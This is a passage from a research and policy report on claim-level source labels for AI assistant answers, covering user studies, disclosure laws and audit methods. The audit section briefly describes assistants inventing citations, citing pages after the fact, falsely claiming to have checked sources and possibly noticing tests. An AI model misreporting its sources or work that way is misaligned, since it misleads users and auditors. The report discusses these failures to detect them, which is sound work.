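| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but the share of errors people caught differed greatly. If exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, the averages in the table imply that people caught about 74% of errors with the full article, 81% with the passages and only 40% with the explanation. People with explanations did well overall because they accepted nearly everything and most of the answers were right.

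Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, which biased the explanations, although its output sometimes included objections to a wrong answer. A more neutral explanation might do less damage. The result still matters for the underpayment claim, where the assistant would list its reasons under an "inference" label. Those reasons could persuade the worker without helping them find the mistake. It would be safer to show the relevant line of the payslip and a sentence from the government page. However, the full article gave the highest accuracy for answers that summarised or combined information, so a short extract should link to the rest of the page.

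A label can also make readers worse at judging a text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. All the comments had the same origin, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them and others that an AI had. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments scored 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label.

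These labels described who wrote a comment, not where a claim came from, but readers who scrutinized a comment less because it was labelled as human-written might do the same with a claim labelled as coming from a government website.

### Few people open the sources

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants opened at least one link in 318 (26%) of the 1,232 cases where links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 did so every time they could. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 (10%) of 1,976 cited answers.

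Checking sources seems to help. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had links but ignored them. They also took about a minute longer per question. Because participants chose whether to click, some of this advantage may come from the clickers being more careful people. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern for trust. Checking removed the undeserved trust that random citations produced, but few participants checked. When they did, the answers scored 7.55 for trust, no better than answers without citations.

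Links can encourage some checking. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw an answer with links clicked more and spent longer on it than people who saw the same answer without links, although the links also gave them more to click.

Source labels might help most when a reader will check only one claim, because they could send the worker to the six-year rule instead of the division. Ordinary citations direct readers to claims the assistant has already looked up, since only those claims have links. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues could measure which claim readers chose to check, because they studied trust in, or acceptance of, whole answers.

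### Confidence ratings and source icons

People say they check AI answers far more often than they actually do in experiments. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, 1.4% always and 3.9% never. Their most common methods were searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources, and few asked the chatbot how confident it was. Four in five had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous month. For health questions, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot was unsure, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday information.

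The survey was the second part of a three-part project, carried out in 2025 by researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Meta. It began with interviews with eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, who looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a medical question with a confidence rating. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant. Their interpretations included:

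- the probability that the answer was correct
- the share of the answer that was accurate
- the share of the answer that came from the cited source
- a sign that the system had already checked the answer

Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview. Someone who sees a 15% chance of error has good reason to check an answer, while someone who thinks the system has already checked it has little reason to do so again. Turkish speakers let confidence affect their choice of the verb ending that marks the source, whereas these interviewees read information about sources into a confidence rating. A standard that marks both source and confidence should make the two marks look different and explain each in plain words.

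One interviewee took a source link as a sign that the chatbot had done research before answering. Assistants often cite documents they never opened, so this assumption is less reasonable for them than for a person. Interviewees also worried about fake links and the effort of reading sources. They preferred short extracts, tied to particular claims and expandable within the answer, over pop-ups or bare links.

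In the final part, 5,151 US adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared in one of six forms:

| Condition | What participants saw with the answer |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" confidence in small text |
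| Confidence bubble | The same rating in a separate chat bubble |
| Confidence percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Source label | Icons representing sources |
| Sources and confidence language | Source icons, with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check |

The indicators made little difference to perceived accuracy or trust. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with source icons averaged 3.79 and those with percentages 3.66, and no two conditions differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. The small confidence label and the source icons each produced higher trust than the percentage by about 0.15 standard deviations, usually considered a very small effect, but neither reliably increased trust compared with showing no indicator.

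Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating the right ones 3.78 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. The confidence ratings could not have helped them tell the difference, because Warren and colleagues attached high and low ratings to both right and wrong answers. A high confidence rating raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, with no sign that the increase was smaller for wrong answers.

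The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. The indicators no longer had an effect, and trust was 1.9 standard deviations higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Indicators could still help people who, like the worker with the payslip, aren't told whether an answer is correct. But the result suggests that a label will not protect a company's reputation once users discover an error. A high confidence rating may even make the damage worse, because trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen one and 0.41 among those who had seen a low one.

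Participants trusted medical answers least, and the confidence ratings seemed to have less effect on their trust in these answers. People may already be cautious about medical advice from a chatbot, in which case a warning would make less difference.

The experiment has limited bearing on a rule about source labels. Participants saw only one answer, in a static screenshot, so they could not open its sources, and they had no decision to make. The icons also applied to the whole answer, so nobody saw one sentence marked as coming from a web page and the next as coming from the model's training.

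### Labels for claims without a source

The closest test of a "from training memory" label is *Trust Me on This* by Łajewska and Balog (2026). They asked people which of two responses to the same question they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. One response in each pair drew on relevant passages. In two of the study's three parts, the other came from the model's memory alone, with an explanation that it had "no traceable origin" or that readers could not reliably check its claims against sources. In the remaining part, the other response covered only one aspect of the topic, and the explanation listed what was missing.

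Participants chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. They switched from the weaker response to the better one in 23 of the 100 comparisons that involved disclosing a missing origin, and in 27 of the 100 that involved linking individual statements to sources or disclosing that this was impossible.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the data. They made their second choice straight after the researchers showed them the explanation, so some may have changed their answer because they thought they were supposed to. The researchers also defined quality by how they produced each response, not by the errors in it. The study therefore shows that people prefer a sourced response once they know which one it is, but not that they became better at rejecting false claims, since a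 correct response from memory would have lost support in the same way.

Participants did not always care about sources. Several dismissed them for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. Others preferred the weaker response because it was clearer or more practical. A worker asking what to say to an employer might similarly favour a confident, specific answer over a well-sourced one.

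Some readers may take a missing source as a reason to distrust an answer. In written comments, 29 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants explained that they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without sources, and one called the absence of links a "red flag". This caution would help the worker if the model had invented the six-year period in the records claim. Since the claim is true, the worker would either do a quick search to confirm it or wrongly reject it.

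*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an assistant's answers about academic papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their confidence and their reliance on the answers did not change significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in reliance. Still, it suggests that more sceptical readers may not act differently, particularly if they are short of time, as several participants were when editing the answers.

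### When only some claims have labels

Labeling some claims can also affect how readers judge the unlabeled ones. The implied truth effect is the tendency to find unmarked items more credible when other items carry warnings. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people 24 news headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warnings modestly reduced belief in those six, but these participants rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than a control group did.

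Pennycook and colleagues argue that it can be rational for readers to trust unmarked headlines more when others carry warnings. Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine ten true and ten false ones. If they put warnings on the ten false ones, 50 true and 40 false headlines remain unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises from 50% to 56%. If they also mark the ten true ones as true, 40 of each remain unmarked and the chance returns to 50%. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the researchers added "TRUE" tags, and the effect on willingness to share unmarked headlines disappeared and even reversed slightly.

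An assistant that labelled only some of its unsourced claims could create the same problem. If it marked the underpayment claim as "inference" but left the six-year rule unlabelled, the worker might assume that somebody had looked the rule up. Requiring a label on every claim would avoid this, provided that "source unknown" was one of the options. Explaining the policy on a help page is unlikely to be enough, because *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

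Labelling only retrieved claims might have the opposite effect. Readers could treat unlabelled claims as doubtful, as Kim and colleagues' participants did with answers that had no links. They could also take the visible sources as support for the whole answer, including the parts that have none. The experiments on headline warnings can't show which inference readers of a partly labelled answer would make, because those warnings, unlike source labels, state that something is probably false.

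A label may lose its effect when every claim carries it. The same 2026 paper describes a study of Airbnb profiles in which the label "AI-written" lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. An assistant without a search tool might put "not looked up" on nearly every sentence, and readers might soon stop noticing it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave readers an answer in which each claim carried its own source label, included both true and false claims, and measured which ones people accepted and checked. An experiment that did so could use answers like the one about the payslip and randomly assign participants to five versions:

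| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No labels | How people judge the claims unaided |
| Ordinary links | Whether labels improve on current products |
| An accurate label on every claim | The effect of full coverage |
| Accurate labels on retrieved claims only | How people treat unlabelled claims |
| Labels shuffled at random between claims | Whether the content of a label matters, or only its presence |

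Researchers could test whether readers' trust depends on the accuracy of labels by shuffling them among claims, much as Ding and colleagues used random links to test citations. If shuffled labels raised trust as much as accurate ones, trust would be useless as a measure of the labels' success.

The answers shown to participants would need false claims under every label, including retrieved claims that repeat an error on the page, and true claims from training memory. The proportions should match those of a real assistant. If every "not looked up" claim were false, participants would quickly learn to reject them all, which would mislead them in ordinary use. Labels could not help anyone judge a claim without checking it if claims of each type were equally likely to be false, though they could still show people how to check.

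Participants should be able to open the sources, search the web and redo the calculation, and should have to make a decision at the end, such as whether the worker has grounds to complain. The researchers would record how often people accepted true and false claims, which claims they checked first, how long they took, and whether the decision was right. Each group would need about 350 people to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who reject a false claim, if each person judged one such claim. A study of that size is feasible, given that Warren and colleagues recruited more than 5,000 people. A follow-up over several weeks could test whether people keep using the labels after the novelty wears off.

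## What the law already requires

Companies decide most of what their assistants disclose, but several laws require certain disclosures. The most common kind requires companies to disclose that AI was involved. Others require them to disclose whose material the AI drew on. A few rules, mainly for medical software and financial research, require people to show the basis for a statement, which is the closest of these requirements to a source label.

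### Notices that AI was used

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add these marks. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to bring that deadline forward to 2 December 2026.

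Article 50 also requires a notice on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Publishers can omit the notice if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. AP also accepts accountability in place of a label, letting its reporters drop an attribution once they have confirmed the statement themselves.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies more detail on marking and labelling. Its first draft, from December 2025, separated fully AI-generated content from content that a person made with AI's help. These categories depend on how much of the work the AI did, so all five claims in the payslip answer would fall into the same one.

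China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add a notice that people can see or hear, plus a hidden one in the file's metadata that names the provider and gives the content a reference number. For text, the visible notice covers the text as a whole and can go at the beginning, at the end, at a suitable point in the middle, or on the screen around the text.

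The Chinese rules for online platforms are a more interesting model because each notice depends on the platform's evidence that AI made the content. A platform that finds a hidden label in a file must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the file, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only detected traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Turkish verb endings also depend on how the speaker knows something, but these notices show users only a degree of certainty.

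In the US, the states have been more active than Congress. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose this when a consumer clearly asks. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed from January to August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't apply to the payslip answer.

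### Whose content went into the model

Some laws require AI companies to describe their training data. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Commission's template for this summary includes a list of the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to post a general description of their datasets, including who owns or supplied them.

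These summaries may help a newspaper work out whether a company used its articles, but they don't connect any document to any claim. A worker could learn that a model's training data included a payroll company's website and still not know whether "six years" came from it.

### The UK's duty on Google

The UK has a duty that applies to individual answers, but it binds only Google. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can set conduct rules for firms it has designated as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. It designated Google in general search in October 2025, consulted on rules about AI in January 2026, and imposed them on 3 June, the first time it had used this power.

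The CMA gives its reasons for the decision in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). It was concerned that publishers had too little choice over whether Google used their pages in its AI, that they knew too little about how Google used them, and that Google did not attribute their content effectively. Better attribution would also let users check what they read, but the duty exists mainly to help publishers decide how to deal with Google.

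The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take reasonable steps to ensure that publishers' content in its AI search features is "attributed clearly, accurately" and that users have "a clear means to access" it. The attribution should also reflect the user's broader experience, design aesthetics and the diversity of sources. Google must also explain publicly how it attributes content and how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI features.

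The duty is broad in some ways. A publisher is anyone who makes content available on the web, so the government's minimum wage page counts as much as a newspaper article. The publisher can be anywhere, as long as the answer is shown to someone in the UK.

The attribution rule covers AI features within Google's search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the separate Gemini assistant. It applies only to content that Google's search crawler collected. If AI Mode gave the payslip answer, Google would have to attribute the £12.71 rate to the page it came from. The rule wouldn't require any mark on the figures from the worker's own payslip, the division or the conclusion that the worker is underpaid.

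It is less clear whether the duty covers the records claim. The model may well have learned the six-year rule from a page that Google's crawler collected, in which case a publisher could argue that the answer contains its content. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which explain how the regulator interprets the duty, do not address attribution for claims from training memory. Google could hardly be expected to link to the source of such a claim, since usually nobody can tell which page it came from.

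According to the notes, if a publisher blocks Google from training on its pages, the CMA also does not require Google to remove content that is already in the models. Suppose a payroll company then blocks its pages from AI search answers as well. The model could still give the company's explanation of the six-year rule from its training data, but without the link that used to accompany it. Giving publishers more control could therefore leave readers with less information about sources.

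### Why the CMA dropped two stricter tests

The CMA's January proposal was stricter on two points. It would have required "sufficient" attribution, and the draft notes referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. The notes also referred to factuality metrics, which measure how accurate Google's AI answers are. The CMA removed the contribution test and the metrics after consultation.

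Many publishers, including the BBC, the Financial Times and Guardian Media Group, wanted a firmer rule. They variously asked for more guidance on what "sufficient" attribution meant, for "prominent" attribution instead, or for a minimum standard. Google argued that no attribution rule was necessary because it already had reasons to credit its sources and would have more once publishers could withdraw their pages. It also warned that the rule might make search worse for users and reduce clicks to publishers' sites.

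Google's most specific objection was to the phrase "significant contribution". It argued that it could not easily determine which content had contributed significantly to an answer, so it might have to show dozens of sources, some of them irrelevant or unreliable. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and that identifying the content it covered was technically hard. It also dropped the word "sufficient" and wrote more concrete requirements, such as a clear way to reach the source, into the duty. However, it rejected the argument that Google needed no rule, citing the company's scale and how quickly AI search is changing.

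In the ProvenAI example, most of the retrieved passages counted as influential, so a loosely worded contribution test could indeed produce a very long list of links.

Still, dropping the phrase removed the only part of the rule that was about dependence. The CMA does not define whether "accurately attributed" means that the linked page supports the claim or that the claim came from it. A narrower test might have avoided Google's objection, such as allowing a link beside a claim only if the model had received text from that page before writing the claim. Google's software could check this from its logs, and the test would shorten the list of permitted links instead of lengthening it.

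On factuality metrics, Google argued that publishing them would reveal commercially sensitive information to rivals, help bad actors manipulate its systems, and give publishers nothing they could act on. The CMA gave three reasons for dropping them:

- Generative AI works with probabilities and can't always be completely accurate.
- If only Google had to publish its figures, people couldn't compare them with those of other services, and Google might suffer unfairly.
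- The CMA had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of comparable services.

The second reason is the strongest, and it comes from the type of power the CMA was using. A rule for one firm with strategic market status can't produce figures for the whole industry, but a general law could. The third reason matters less to a reader than to a publisher choosing between services. If every assistant got the same share of answers wrong, the worker would still want to know that share.

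Google must explain the steps it takes to measure factuality but does not have to disclose the results. It may also leave out information whose disclosure would significantly harm its legitimate business interests, though it must tell the CMA what it omitted and why.

Some publishers also asked for a formal process for correcting wrong attributions. Google replied that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons already dealt with systemic problems. The CMA agreed that the buttons had limits but thought a dedicated complaints process would be too burdensome because Google's index covers several billion websites. A publisher can still withdraw the affected page, which protects its reputation but doesn't correct the answer for people who have already read it.

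### What Google had changed by the deadline

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the duty. Its main changes before then were a control for publishers, a published explanation of how it attributes sources, and new data on clicks.

The control lets publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI search features. Google made it available worldwide on 31 August, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Publishers complained that they couldn't leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Several were also unwilling to try it until they knew how many readers the AI features sent them. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold single pages.

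The explanation appeared in November as Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes its account of how links get into an answer:

1. Google ranks pages for the user's search and, for AI Overviews, gives the model short extracts from them.
2. The model may run related searches to cover different parts of the question.
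3. The model writes its answer using the results, then cites pages that support the information. Google calls this last step "corroboration".
4. Google decides which of the supporting links to show and how, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

Google is unusually direct here about what a link in a consumer product means, saying that a linked page supports the information beside it. It does not promise that the information came from that page, so a post-rationalised citation would fit the description. The fourth step also means that a page can inform an answer without appearing beside it. For most of these links, the label "found in a retrieved page" would fit better than "taken from a retrieved page". Software logs can justify the first label for the rate claim.

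The document also covers checks before an answer appears, ongoing evaluation, and how publishers can report mistakes. These are largely the topics the CMA asked Google to explain. But Google wrote the document for website owners, and the worker reading an AI Overview is unlikely to come across it.

Google released the click data two days before the deadline. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reports that Google's free tool for website owners now shows how many clicks AI Overviews and AI Mode produce, along with the click-through rate, the share of appearances that lead to a click. The CMA could require this data only for answers shown in the UK, but Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) reports that Google gave it to publishers worldwide.

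Early results conflict. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) quotes Google as saying that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Most sites in Wilson-Beales's own sample did not, though the sample is small and does not represent the web. Between the two periods compared, all of the sampled sites appeared more often in AI search, but click-through rates fell for most.

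The data could be useful for studying source labels. Experiments have found that few people open the links beside an answer, and Google now measures this at a vast scale. But publishers see only the figures for their own pages, and a click doesn't show which claim the reader wanted to check.

None of these changes shows that Google's links have become more accurate. Neither audit of AI Overviews described earlier could test this, because Xu and colleagues collected their data before the CMA imposed the duty and the health audit came before the deadline. The health audit found some overviews with no citations. Such an overview might be hard to reconcile with the duty if it drew on web pages, but the CMA hasn't set a minimum number of links or level of coverage. It will judge compliance partly from Google's periodic reports.

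### Clinical software that doctors can check

US law gives some medical software a strong incentive to show its reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain programs that make recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
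- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is similar to a source label. If a program recommends a lower dose of a drug, the doctor should be able to find out which test results and guideline led to that advice. FDA guidance asks developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it was built and tested on, and what information about the patient is missing or unusual.

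The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a regulated device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes it more important that doctors can check the basis for a recommendation, since a doctor who sees one option has no alternatives on the screen to prompt them to reconsider.

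The condition doesn't specify what form the basis should take. A language model could choose its recommendation first, then write a persuasive explanation for the doctor to review. In the CSIRO experiment on threatened animals, people caught far fewer errors with a model's explanation than with relevant passages from the source. Doctors know far more about medicine than those participants knew about the animals, but the experiment is still a reason to prefer showing doctors the test result and the guideline itself.

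The exemption also covers only software for health professionals, so a developer can't use it for an app that advises patients, however clearly the app shows its sources. Congress assumed that a reader needs some expertise to review the basis of medical advice. The need for expertise is less of a problem for the payslip answer, because the worker can check most of its claims with a calculator and a government website.

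### Truth-seeking models for federal agencies

A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order in memo M-26-04 in December 2025.

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts. A company that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

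The principle covers truth and certainty but not sources. An assistant could satisfy it by stating the six-year rule correctly from training memory, without mentioning that it had looked nothing up. The documents OMB tells agencies to request at minimum, such as a model description and a user guide, also cover only the product as a whole. The memo is still a useful precedent for how a labelling rule might begin. An agency could require source labels in a contract for its own assistant, and the company would have to supply them or lose the sale.

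### Facts and opinions in investment research

Investment research has the nearest legal equivalent to labels on individual claims. Since the early 2000s, EU law has required people who write published recommendations to buy or sell shares to keep facts separate from interpretation, because this advice can move the market and readers may mistake a guess for a reported figure.

The current rules are in Delegated Regulation 2016/958, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. They require the writer to:

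- distinguish facts clearly from interpretations, estimates and opinions
- indicate all substantial sources of information clearly and prominently
- use reliable sources, or state clearly where there is doubt about them
- label forecasts and price targets as such and give the main assumptions behind them

These duties cover much of what a source label would tell the worker. For the payslip answer, they would require the assistant to identify the payslip and the government page, present the underpayment claim as a conclusion, and state that it assumes the worker is at least 21. The duties resemble the standards for US intelligence analysts, but they are law and apply to private firms.

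They are less helpful on the records claim. The regulation's test is whether a source is reliable, which assumes that the writer has a source and knows what it is. The regulation also lets the writer choose the format, so all the facts could go in one section and all the opinions in another, without any sentence being marked.

US rules are looser. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, requires firms to have policies ensuring that the purported facts in their research are based on reliable information. Any rating or price target must have a reasonable basis and come with an explanation of the valuation method and the risks. A brokerage using AI to draft its research would have to meet the same standards. A general assistant answering one person's question about a share probably falls outside both sets of rules, because they were written for research that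 firms distribute to clients or the public.

### Asking for the source of personal data

European data protection law comes even closer to letting people ask for the source of a single claim. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation got the data from someone other than the person asking, it must also provide "any available information as to their source".

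The privacy group noyb tested this right in 2024 with a complaint to Austria's data protection authority. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and noyb said OpenAI could neither correct the date nor say where it came from. The word "available" may limit the right, since a company can't hand over information it doesn't have. The right also covers only personal data and works only on request, so it wouldn't cover the six-year rule.

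### Whether any law requires claim-level labels

None of these laws requires an assistant to mark each claim with what it rests on. They differ in the smallest thing that a disclosure has to describe:

| Rule | Who must disclose | Smallest thing the disclosure describes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers and users of AI systems | A piece of content |
| China's labelling measures | AI providers and online platforms | A piece of content |
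| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers | An image, video or audio file |
| UK duty on Google | Google | A publisher's content within an answer |
| FDA exemption | Makers of clinical software who want it | A recommendation |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | Companies selling to federal agencies | A model or product |
| EU investment rules | Writers of investment recommendations | A fact, opinion or forecast |
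| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisations holding personal data | An item of personal data |

This section covers the EU, the UK, China, US federal rules and two US states. It leaves out most other countries, the other 48 states, and many professional and court rules, so a narrower duty could exist elsewhere. South Korea and India, for example, have their own rules on labelling AI-generated content.

Existing law covers claims from a model's training memory least well. The investment rules and the FDA exemption assume that a writer or developer can identify the basis of a statement, and the UK duty covers only material that a crawler collected. A legislator could borrow the separation of fact from opinion and the duty to state assumptions with few changes, but would have to write a category such as "not looked up" from scratch.

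## How compliance could be verified

An auditor could run some checks for compliance with a labelling rule using an ordinary user account. Others require the company's logs, or the ability to change what the model reads and run it again. The table lists five checks from easiest to hardest.

| Check | Method | Access needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label is present | Count the claims that carry one | The answer | The count depends on how the auditor splits the answer |
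| The link opens | Fetch the address | The answer and the web | A blocked or altered page looks like an invented one |
| The source supports the claim | A person or an AI judge compares the two | The cited text as it stood that day | The judge is too strict or too lenient |
| The system fetched the source | Search the retrieval log | The company's logs | The log is incomplete or false |
| The claim depended on the source | Change the source and ask again | Control over the text the model receives | The model rejects the change or notices the test |

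Passing one check does not imply passing the next. A post-rationalised citation, for example, can pass the first four and fail the fifth.

### Labels, links and support

Software can count labels cheaply, but a company could get a perfect score by putting the same label on every sentence.

An auditor can catch some invented sources by opening the links. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that fetches every web address an AI agent cites, and reports that it caught 78.4% of fabricated citations. The check can fail when websites limit automated requests, block visitors from some countries or change their pages, which can make a genuine citation look invented. The auditor should therefore record "could not open" separately from "does not exist", and the company should keep a dated copy of each cited page.

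Many auditors would use an AI judge to check whether a cited source supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) contains typical instructions for judging legal citations. The judge receives a paragraph with the citation marked, along with the cited pages. It decides whether those pages address the same legal issue as the paragraph, identifies the relevant rule, and answers yes or no with a short reason. The reason helps a lawyer reviewing the verdict see where the judge went wrong.

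Simpler checks can be very unreliable. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that accepts a passage if it contains at least half of the claim's words. In 20 examples, the rule accepted 8 of the 11 passages that did not support their claims. Such a rule would accept a page giving the £10.85 rate as support for a claim of £12.71, because the rest of the wording matches. Adding checks for mismatched numbers, mismatched names and contradictions removed all 8 errors. On a larger test, a checker designed to notice conflicts still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, and 9.4% when the type of failure was new to it.

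### Retrieval logs and signed records

An auditor can use the retrieval log to confirm that a cited page reached the model before the model wrote the claim.

Confirming that something did not happen requires more of the log than confirming that it did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker for claims about an AI agent's recorded behaviour. The checker verifies that the agent used a tool by looking at the cited events, but it searches all the recorded calls to verify that the agent did not use one. If it cannot retrieve a required source, it rejects the claim and gives the reason. An auditor would similarly need the complete log, not an extract, to verify a "not looked up" label.

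However, the company writes the log, and a system that is faulty or designed to deceive can omit or invent entries. Several researchers therefore propose signed records. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, and the proposals differ mainly in who holds the key and what the signature covers.

In Basu's system, the software around the model holds the key. After each tool call, the software signs a receipt that identifies the tool and contains fingerprints (short codes calculated from the data) of its input and output. The model then labels each of its claims as, for example, direct tool output, inference or an outside source, and the software compares the labels with the receipts. Basu tested this on 1,200 simulated answers with planted errors:

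| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the assistant never fetched | 78.4% |

The system also wrongly flagged 4% of 600 clean answers. Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Still, the checks added less than 15 milliseconds per answer, so a company could run them on everything its assistant writes.

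A model should not be able to get a claim signed just by asserting it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) sorts records into seven classes, including statements from the user, results verified by a tool, inferences and the model's own narration. The software provides no way to sign the model's narration, so a sentence such as "I checked the regulations" can't become a signed record.

A company could also attach a genuine log entry to the wrong claim. Hu and colleagues' receipts make this detectable by tying together the exact words of the claim, the cited passage, the version of the source, and the sequence of events that produced the answer. The researchers made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a receipt to another claim or another version of a page, and the receipts exposed 1,275 of them. When the substitution switched claims, the receipts exposed 99% of cases, compared with 18% for a citation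 with a separate log. A valid receipt doesn't show that the passage supports the claim, and the method assumes that the software recorded events accurately.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) removes part of that assumption by having the outside service sign the receipt. When the assistant fetched the minimum wage page, the government's website would sign a record of the request and its reply. The assistant's company couldn't forge this record without the website's key. The website would encrypt the record for the person who owns the agent and add it to a public log.

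This design has several gaps. The company running the log could return only 10 of 20 receipts without the owner knowing that any were missing. A search company that answers from its own stored copies of web pages might not contact the website. Websites also have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera reports that none had adopted the system in 2026.

### What the checks reveal about users

Hu and colleagues' receipts contain the quoted passage, so they would expose the worker's pay, as would the PROV record of the hourly claim. Storing only a fingerprint of the figure would not hide it well, because someone could calculate the fingerprints of plausible wages until one matched.

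The contents of Figuera's receipts are encrypted, but the public log still shows which service signed each receipt and a code derived from the agent's access token. An observer who saw the same code on entries from a debt charity and an employment tribunal could learn a lot about a person without knowing their name. Fetching a cited page again can also cause problems if the address is a private link to someone's document.

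A rule could limit how long companies keep detailed records and how much of them auditors see, by setting a fixed retention period and giving auditors only a random sample. An auditor checking a claim labelled "user's document" would still need to see the relevant part of that document. Auditors could avoid this by using test questions with invented documents, such as payslips, but a company might treat test questions differently from real ones.

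### How many claims to check

Suppose an auditor expects about 5% of an assistant's labels to be wrong and wants to estimate the rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the claims are independent, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected failure rate and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.02, the auditor needs about 456 claims.

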